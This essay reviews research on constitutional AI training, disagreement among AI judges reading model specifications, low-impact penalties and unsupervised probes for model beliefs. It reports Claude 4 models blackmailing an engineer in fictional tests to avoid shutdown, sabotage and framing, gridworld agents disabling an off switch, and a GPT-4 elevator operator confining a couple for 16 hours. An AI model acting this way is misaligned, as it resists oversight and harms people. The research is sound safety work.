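In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write a chatbot's constitution by proposing rules and voting on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that this kind of training couldn't achieve, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for the last reason, because a principle can't give a chatbot a way to contact the police.

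To decide which statements to keep, the researchers divided the voters into two groups with different voting patterns and calculated

score = P(agree | first group) × P(agree | second group)

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. The cutoff came from the training method. The researchers knew the method worked with Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the top-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas.

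They also merged similar statements. When a judge picks principles at random, repeating an idea in several of them gives it more weight. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times.

Finally, the researchers had to rewrite every statement as a comparison. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The original sets a standard, but the new version ranks two answers, so the judge has to pick one even when both are rude. It also favors the more respectful answer when both are respectful enough, which could push training past what the participants wanted. Huang and colleagues kept their edits as light as they could and acknowledged that the rewriting, merging and cutoff all affect how well the result represents the public.

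"Collective Constitutional AI" trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and random seeds for both. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
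| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. In another test, the model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions. It was also more willing to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer.

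The constitution's text may matter more than the similar scores suggest. Both models trained on the same harmful prompts, although the public had asked for things like accessibility for people with disabilities. A model can learn from a principle about accessibility only when one answer is more accessible than the other, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers may seldom produce such pairs. Huang and colleagues thought prompts chosen to suit the public constitution might have worked better. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

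### A small open model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the 2022 procedure on Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score for ordinary conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that drop came from the second question in each conversation, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with 6.84 to 6.63 on the first.

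The trained model also sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly offering more help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the model's revised answers ended in strings of emojis. Fine-tuning on these answers taught the model to repeat itself, and it began repeating whole sentences. Zhang now recommends cleaning the revised answers for small models, a step the 2022 procedure does not include.

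Zhang concludes that models need to reach a certain size before they can improve themselves this way. This is plausible, given that the general principle failed in all but the largest preference model, but the experiment can't establish it because it tested only one size and changed several other things. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judged the answers. Zhang doesn't describe mixing helpfulness data into either stage, and leaving it out might explain some of the lost conversational ability. Zhang also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. The usual form of this method uses only which answer won, so it discards the judge's confidence, although Bai and colleagues had found that labels without it worked much worse.

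Developers can also use a similar method with a different constitution. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

### What developers do with these documents now

Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company wants Claude to reason about values in unfamiliar situations, not just follow rules. Such a text is hard to use one randomly chosen sentence at a time. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to write training material, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, and to rank possible answers.

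*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's training uses the constitution in documents that discuss it, in example conversations and in reinforcement learning. The researchers were trying to stop the Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer in fictional tests, which the models sometimes did to avoid being shut down. Most earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while these tests let the model act on its own with software tools.

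The obvious remedy, training on similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, helped much less than the researchers expected. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical explanations | About 3% |
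| Nearly three times as many of these | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice examples totaled 3 million tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. They also looked much less like the tests, so their success is better evidence that the model learned something general. To produce them, Claude drafted an answer, reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. This is the 2022 idea of revising an answer in light of a principle. Skipping the rewrite raised misbehavior from about 1% to 19%, while skipping the separate step of improving the user's question raised it only to 2%.

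The comparison also meets this report's test for underdetermination. Both versions were instructed to follow the same constitution when drafting answers, but only one then rewrote its drafts. A developer who stopped at the draft would have concluded that the advice barely helped.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the same information either as documents or as chats in which a user asks about Claude's values. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents, but the advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. In another experiment, adding a large set of documents and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

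OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before answering. The policy doesn't determine which examples of this reasoning to train on, or how many. Microsoft has not yet used its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in training. The draft, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, and THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

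### The same examples, different lessons

Examples of good behavior usually fit more than one explanation. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two copies of a model trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained such preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After training on the conversations, the first copy preferred affordable art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

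This extra reading is called midtraining because it comes between a model's general training on text and its fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also used it to teach a model why it shouldn't cause harm to avoid being replaced. In tests where the model worked as a company's email agent, midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced misbehavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A baseline modeled on only the first, supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment reached 48% and 14%, so the comparison doesn't show how the full method would have done. With much more fine-tuning data, a similar baseline on Qwen3 also brought misbehavior close to zero.

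They then compared three versions of a text with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the reasons behind them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions made the models behave better. Qwen2.5 misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

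These gains can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a charter meant to share work fairly, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When tested on decisions where another crew was cheaper, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that chose a cheaper crew over the charter's choice lowered this to 13%.

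Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change, because both versions knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. Developers who test only whether a model can explain its constitution could miss a failure this large.

Models also complied poorly with rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a constitution will cover situations nobody can demonstrate in advance.

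Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once, in a simple invented setting, and they expect large developers to have better methods. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that later training on harmless material can erase a behavior learned in fine-tuning, even when the model stays just as capable.

Researchers disagree about whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that they did, and that the models kept improving. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on the charter raised compliance by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They also cite an OpenAI study from March 2026 in which the effects mostly disappeared after training in reasoning.

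The experiments may not contradict each other, because they rewarded different things. Anthropic's test used reinforcement learning to train the model to be harmless, which is also a goal of the constitution. In the shipping test, a model could earn the reward by following the charter or by picking the cheapest crew. Commercial models also train on many tasks, such as programming, whose rewards are unrelated to a constitution and may sometimes favor breaking it. Kutasov and colleagues say developers still need a way to ensure these rewards are consistent with the constitution. They don't claim their own methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

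## Do different readers apply the same written principles the same way?

Constitutional training needs a judge, usually an AI model, to decide which answers fit the principles. Two developers could use the same principles and training procedure and still reward different answers, because their judges interpret the principles differently. Researchers have measured how often judges disagree, mostly without training a model on the results.

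### Five judges and 56 principles

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families served as judges. Each assessed whether a chatbot's answer in a real conversation with a person complied with a single principle. The judges applied all 56 principles to 1,000 conversations, and the five most disputed principles to 5,000.

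He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy, using the same formula as the Neutrality score for agents that choose between short and long runs. A panel of ten judges scores 1 bit when it splits five to five, about 0.47 when it splits nine to one, and 0 when all ten agree. A panel of five scores 0.72 when one judge dissents and 0.97 when two do.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. The most disputed principle was a requirement to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges disagreed about it on 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. A principle about respecting freedom of thought and religion was one of the least disputed, but they still disagreed about it on 21%.

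Some of this disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues reworded the principles. Anthropic's originals ask which of two answers is better, while the reworded versions set requirements for a single answer. Suppose someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. A judge comparing two answers can decide that neither has anything to do with equality and rate them about even, but a judge who has to say whether one answer "clearly recognizes" equality must choose between a literal no and a charitable yes. The figures may therefore overstate how much judges would disagree in training that compares pairs.

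### Telling the judges how to read

Courts have conventions for reading statutes, and He and colleagues turned 12 of them into instructions for the judges. One was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore any wider purpose. Another was to serve the purpose even where that meant departing from the words. Others were more specific, such as treating a list as complete or assuming that every word adds meaning.

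| The answer must... | Entropy with no method | With the best method | With the worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

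The best method for each principle reduced entropy by between a quarter and a third, but no one method was best for every principle. Treating lists as complete worked best for the equality principle and worst for the one about assumptions. The best single method for all five principles was to give every word some effect, which lowered average entropy from 0.67 to 0.52.

Without the instruction, all five judges leaned towards broad, purpose-based readings, though most read a few principles narrowly, including a ban on offending non-western cultural traditions.

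The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why such methods can reduce disagreement but not remove it. In a passage quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), he observes that rules of interpretation themselves use general terms, so they cannot "provide for their own interpretation". A judge told to follow a principle's purpose still has to decide what that purpose is. Giving all five judges that instruction lowered the entropy of the equality principle only from 0.81 to 0.75.

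### Rewriting the principles

He and colleagues also tried rewording the principles. A small model proposed new versions, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement. They also trained the small model directly, rewarding it for agreement among readers and for staying close to the original text. On five principles, the best revisions that kept the meaning reduced entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

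Rewriting the principles looks much better than prescribing a method, but the two results aren't comparable because the second experiment used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which applied each of the 12 methods in turn, instead of five different models. The choice of readers matters a lot. The equality principle divided the five models more than any other, but caused almost no disagreement when Qwen2.5-32B switched between methods. He and colleagues didn't test the rewritten principles on the five models, so we don't know whether better wording would make different models agree.

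The rewriting also changed what some principles require. An answer originally had to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revised version requires only that it not promote or condone them. A cake recipe satisfies the revised version, but it satisfies the original only if the reader counts silence as opposition. A neutral answer about the history of slavery also satisfies the revision but arguably breaks the original. Even so, a majority of seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning.

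One revision turned the principle "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme", which the human reviewers rejected. Readers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, so searching only for rules that readers apply the same way can favor a rule that nobody wanted.

### Cases where principles conflict

Developers have since moved from short lists to model specifications, long documents that set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that these documents handle badly. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that brought each pair of values into conflict. In one request, a user with 30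 minutes before a board meeting wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored each value. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 led most of them to disagree. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The companies also train their models on different documents, so much of the disagreement doesn't come from models reading a shared text differently.

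In a closer test of reading, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read all of OpenAI's Model Spec and judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. On average, two judges agreed 72% of the time. Judges who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The improvement over chance, as a share of the maximum possible, was therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42. Statisticians call this measure kappa and usually describe 0.42 as moderate agreement.

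Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and found that most came from different interpretations, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude rated it a violation because the Model Spec calls for factual accuracy and the omissions were deliberate. Both readings are reasonable, and the Model Spec doesn't specify which is correct.

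A company that used Claude to audit these answers would report many more problems than one that used o3. By that measure, the document doesn't fully determine which answers comply. The effect on training is less clear, because nobody in these studies trained two assistants on the competing verdicts. If a judge consistently interpreted "factual" in a particular way, the effect would not cancel out over many examples as random errors partly would.

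### Contradiction or loose wording?

Zhang and colleagues also inferred contradictions in the Model Spec from models' behavior. They reasoned that if five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. All five OpenAI models failed the compliance check on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where their answers differed least.

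Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) consider this evidence indirect in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Models may disagree because their training differed, and nobody outside the company knows which version of the document was used to train which model. Models may also all resolve a contradiction in the same way, so comparing their answers would not reveal it.

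The researchers instead audited the text of the August 2026 Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts between related rules of equal rank. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation where both rules apply, show that no answer could satisfy both, and explain why the document's exceptions and examples didn't resolve the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without these requirements, the same model reported 221 conflicts, of which only three held up.

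In one of the five, a developer's program requests a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will use the output automatically. One rule is to translate without comment, and another is to point out false premises. More detail could resolve this conflict by specifying which rule takes priority.

The audit found only five conflicts among 405 rules, although it may have missed some. In the 2025 study, the judges who read the Model Spec disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers. The document has changed since then and the study's requests were unusually hard, but the gap suggests that loose wording causes far more disagreement than conflicts between rules do.

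### One rule at a time, or all of them

A single judge can also apply the same rule differently when it assesses that rule alongside others. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six judge models assess 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec. Each judge assessed the rules one by one in separate sessions, then all 57 together. The verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. Nearly all of these changes were towards more lenient verdicts when the rules were assessed together.

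In one conversation, a chatbot said that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when given the full set of rules. All six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a safety-critical rule, which forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given, when they had the full set.

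The researchers called a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the whole set of rules differed from what its separate verdicts implied. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Accumulated false alarms may explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers each time it reads a rule alone, 57 independent readings will produce at least one false alarm about 68% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). But false alarms can't explain why judges became more lenient on the same rule and conversation.

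It is also unclear which verdict is right. Courts often read a clause in light of the rest of the statute, and an AI judge that sees only "be concise" may apply it too strictly. Liao and colleagues object mainly that the judge doesn't disclose when it relaxes one rule in light of the others, so a developer who meant a rule to be absolute may not notice that it has become weaker. The original constitutional procedure shows the judge one random principle at a time, which avoids this weakening but also prevents the judge from balancing principles.

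Requiring judges to give a verdict on each rule before giving an overall verdict made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. The two best rewrites of the rules also helped, making about a fifth of the conversations consistent while making 4% inconsistent. Both rewrites added rules about which other rules take priority.

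### What courts have and training lacks

Human judges also disagree about what words mean, but legal systems have ways to limit the effects. A higher court can overturn a reading, and its decision binds later judges. Some laws outrank others, as federal law outranks state law in the United States. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, and courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to follow.

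In the 2022 version of constitutional training, all principles had the same rank, earlier verdicts did not bind later ones, and nobody could appeal them. Newer documents rank their principles. OpenAI's document has five levels of authority, so Xie and colleagues could ignore conflicts between levels. It also includes worked examples, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) objects that a principle like "uphold fairness" comes with only a few short scenarios.

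Courts also expect judges to give reasons. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a judge would normally compare several definitions of a contested word and justify choosing one, whereas a language model may present a single reading as fact. This criticism is about courts that consult chatbots, but it applies at least as strongly to training, where the assistant may receive only a score, with no reasons.

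### Adding decided cases

Caputo proposes supplementing the principles with something like precedent. People would choose principles on a platform like the one Huang and colleagues used. A language model would then invent borderline cases for each principle, and the participants would decide them and give reasons. A developer would train a model on both the principles and these decisions, so that "fairness" would get part of its meaning from what people had called fair. Caputo would also rank the principles, so that protections for minorities could override majority opinion.

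An advantage of cases is that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reason. For instance, most might accept that a website should treat a 12-year-old differently from an adult, though some care about privacy and others about parents' authority. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

Sunstein also identified the main difficulty, which is that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways. A decision about a 12-year-old doesn't show whether age, the type of website or the parents' wishes mattered. Li and colleagues found the same ambiguity when identical conversations about cheese taught one model to like affordable things and another to like American ones. Caputo proposes using principles and cases together, so that each clarifies the other, and says experiments are needed to find out whether this works.

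Existing results give the idea some support. When Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples from what the models read, the models followed the unfamiliar clauses of the shipping charter less well. Many of the false conflicts in the Model Spec disappeared once someone read the examples and exceptions around the rules. Neither experiment used public deliberation or a growing body of precedent, which are the more ambitious parts of the proposal.

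### Is the vagueness deliberate?

These remedies all aim to reduce disagreement, but lawmakers sometimes write vaguely on purpose. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A standard leads to more arguments, but it also covers conditions that a fixed limit doesn't account for, such as fog.

Hart argued that lawmakers can't settle every case in advance because they don't know what situations will arise and haven't decided what they would want in each. His best-known example is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers cars, but when a child turns up with an electric toy car, the authorities have to decide for the first time how much quiet they would give up for children's play. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its "open texture". Flexibility has value, as He and colleagues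 accept, and they add that vague wording can help people who disagree to adopt a text at all.

None of these studies tests whether standards handle unforeseen cases better than rules when an AI applies them. A direct test would involve writing the same policy as rules and as standards, collecting cases the writers hadn't anticipated, and having people decide which version gave better results. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

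Rules produce more consistent verdicts. When Qwen2.5-32B switched between methods of interpretation, its verdicts hardly changed for bans such as those on threats and specific medical advice (entropy of at most 0.04), but they varied more for the instruction to minimize existential risks (0.54). Entropy measures only whether the interpretations agree, so the song-or-rhyme rule would probably do well too.

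Results from Li and colleagues give some support to the other side. Their model misused its safety policies less often after reading the reasons for its rules than after reading more detailed rules. Reasons differ from a vague standard, but both leave the model to work out what to do in a new situation.

He and colleagues describe a case in which that judgment went wrong. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the story, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic and a government lockdown. GPT-4 shut the doors to protect them and still wouldn't let them out after 16 hours of shouting and crying. This was one conversation with an old model, so it is weak evidence of how current models would behave. But it illustrates why He and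 colleagues think the value of vague wording depends on the institutions around it. A court could have ordered the couple's release and told the next elevator operator that confinement counts as harm.

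## Do other safety proposals show the same pattern?

Unlike a constitution, which runs to pages, some safety proposals fit in a phrase, such as "have low impact" or "find out what the model believes". Both caused problems when researchers wrote them as code, though the problems were quite different. Another short proposal, "do what your overseer would approve of", needed far fewer repairs.

### Low impact

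Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A reward based only on delivering the box quickly gives the robot no incentive to go around the vase. Designers can't list everything a robot might break, so they want a general instruction to avoid unnecessary disruption. Banning all irreversible changes would be too strict because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

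Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the instruction as a penalty. At each step the agent receives

reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the world is from some baseline, and β sets how heavily the robot is penalized for that distance. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the second or two that the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette. The programmer has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight, because the instruction "have low impact" doesn't specify any of them.

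One obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the sushi once the customer eats it, so the agent loses points when that happens, even though it didn't cause the change. With this baseline and a measure sensitive to losing the sushi, the agent took the sushi off the belt.

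Another natural baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer from eating, because he would have eaten anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty, say 2 points, for each step that the vase stays intact past that point. If the agent leaves the vase safe for the remaining 15 steps, it loses 30 points and ends with 20. If it puts the vase back and lets it break, it loses points for perhaps three steps and ends with 44. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues saw this behavior in their simulations.

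The sushi and vase worlds are physically almost the same. In each, an object rides to the end of a belt, and then something irreversible happens to it. People want this to happen to the sushi but not to the vase, and neither baseline contains that information. Two programmers could both follow "have low impact" but choose different baselines, and so build agents that treat the vase in opposite ways.

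*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compared each action with doing nothing for that one step. In the vase example, taking the vase off the belt loses the agent 2 points once, and putting it back loses another 2. The agent keeps 48 points if it leaves the vase off the belt and 46 if it puts it back. This works only if the program looks ahead, because the vase is still intact just after the agent puts it back.

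### Measuring the change

The measure *d* causes problems of its own. A simple version checks whether the agent could still return to the baseline, and gives the maximum penalty if it can't. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in the gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can't fully undo a push in either direction, since even after a sideways push it ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent took the short route and jammed the box in a corner. The measure also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

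Their alternative, relative reachability, considers every possible state *s* of the world:

*d* = average over all *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same state, falls as the number of steps needed to get from *x* to *y* grows, and is 0 if the agent can never reach *y* from *x*. Pushing a box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, so the penalty is larger.

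Turner and colleagues measured the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could earn by pursuing goal *i* from then on. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that very different goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with any goal that needs a clean floor.

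The vertical bars in the formula penalize the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent that is about to be shut down from disabling its off switch. The agent would lose nearly all its abilities if it did nothing, so disabling the switch counts as a gain. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

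Turner and colleagues tested variants of their agent in five gridworlds, each with one thing the agent should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Version | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Full version | Nowhere |
| Starting state as the baseline | Off switch, pallet |
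| Never having acted as the baseline | Vase |
| Penalty for losses only | Off switch |
| Learning by trial and error, without a model of the world | Off switch |
| Relative reachability, with an earlier baseline and losses only | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

Every change to the full version caused at least one failure. Turner and colleagues credit its success to these design choices, and expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains. The difference between the two measures therefore mattered less, at least in these small worlds, than the choice of baseline and whether to count gains, which either team could have decided differently.

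The full version also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. Without a model, the penalty for disabling the switch was far too small. Suppose one of the random goals gives the agent a point for every step it stays on. With the discount Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and disabling it one step later is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1 point, although the agent would lose all 250 if it were actually shut down.

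Raising the weight didn't solve this. The learning agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1, but then it never reached its goal in any of the worlds, because finishing earned it 1 minus the weight, which was negative.

Krakovna and colleagues set the penalty's weight by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the best hidden score, which measures what the designers really wanted. A designer who had that score for a real task could reward the agent for it directly. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy weight and lowering it until the agent gets something done. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended the method to other ways of scoring actions and adjusted the weight while the agent runs, with a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Designers then don't have to guess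 the weight, but somebody still has to define an undesirable outcome, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

"Doing nothing" can also be the wrong baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road and does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a baseline like "keep following the road", but found it hard to define one without reference to the particular task. Better choices filled most of the gaps in "have low impact", but filling this one seems to require knowing what is normal in each task.

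### Looking for beliefs by their consistency

A programmer who reads "have low impact" soon notices that the instruction is incomplete. The next proposal came with a complete formula, which left no obvious questions.

Language models sometimes state falsehoods even when their internal activity contains the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find the answer in that activity without training on correct answers. They argued that truth has a logical structure that few other features inside a model are likely to share. For instance, a statement and its negation can't both be true.

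They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". A probe, which is a very simple program trained on the model's internal activity, assigned each version a probability of being true. Call these *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training the probe meant minimizing

loss = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + [min(*p*₊, *p*₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes the probe for answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

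The method, called contrast-consistent search, worked fairly well. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues filled the prompts with wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall.

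The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "yes", because swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. They also described a possible way to identify the "yes" output without labels.

The ambiguity turned out to be much larger. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the best possible loss. For example, suppose a probe outputs *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0. With ten questions there are 1,024 ways to assign yes and no, and all of them, including the correct one, have the same loss. A second theorem extends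 this to imperfect probes by showing that, for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

This doesn't prove that training will find a wrong probe. A simple probe may be unable to count letters, and truth might happen to be the easiest feature to find. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Although the probes differed only in their random starting values, many of them instead identified the added word perfectly.

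Text in real datasets rarely ends in "Banana", so a more realistic test used a prompt that described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In another test, the prompt described only her general attitude, and almost half the probes still predicted her opinion on texts about companies.

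The formula is exact, but it underdetermines what a probe measures, because probes that measure different things can satisfy it equally well. Something else must have led the original probes towards the truth. Farquhar and colleagues found that a standard statistical technique, which picks out the direction in which the model's internal activity varies most, made similar predictions without using the consistency loss. In the original experiments, this technique had been about 97–98% as effective as using the loss. The original probes probably succeeded mostly because each "Yes" was paired with a "No", with the argument about logic contributing little.

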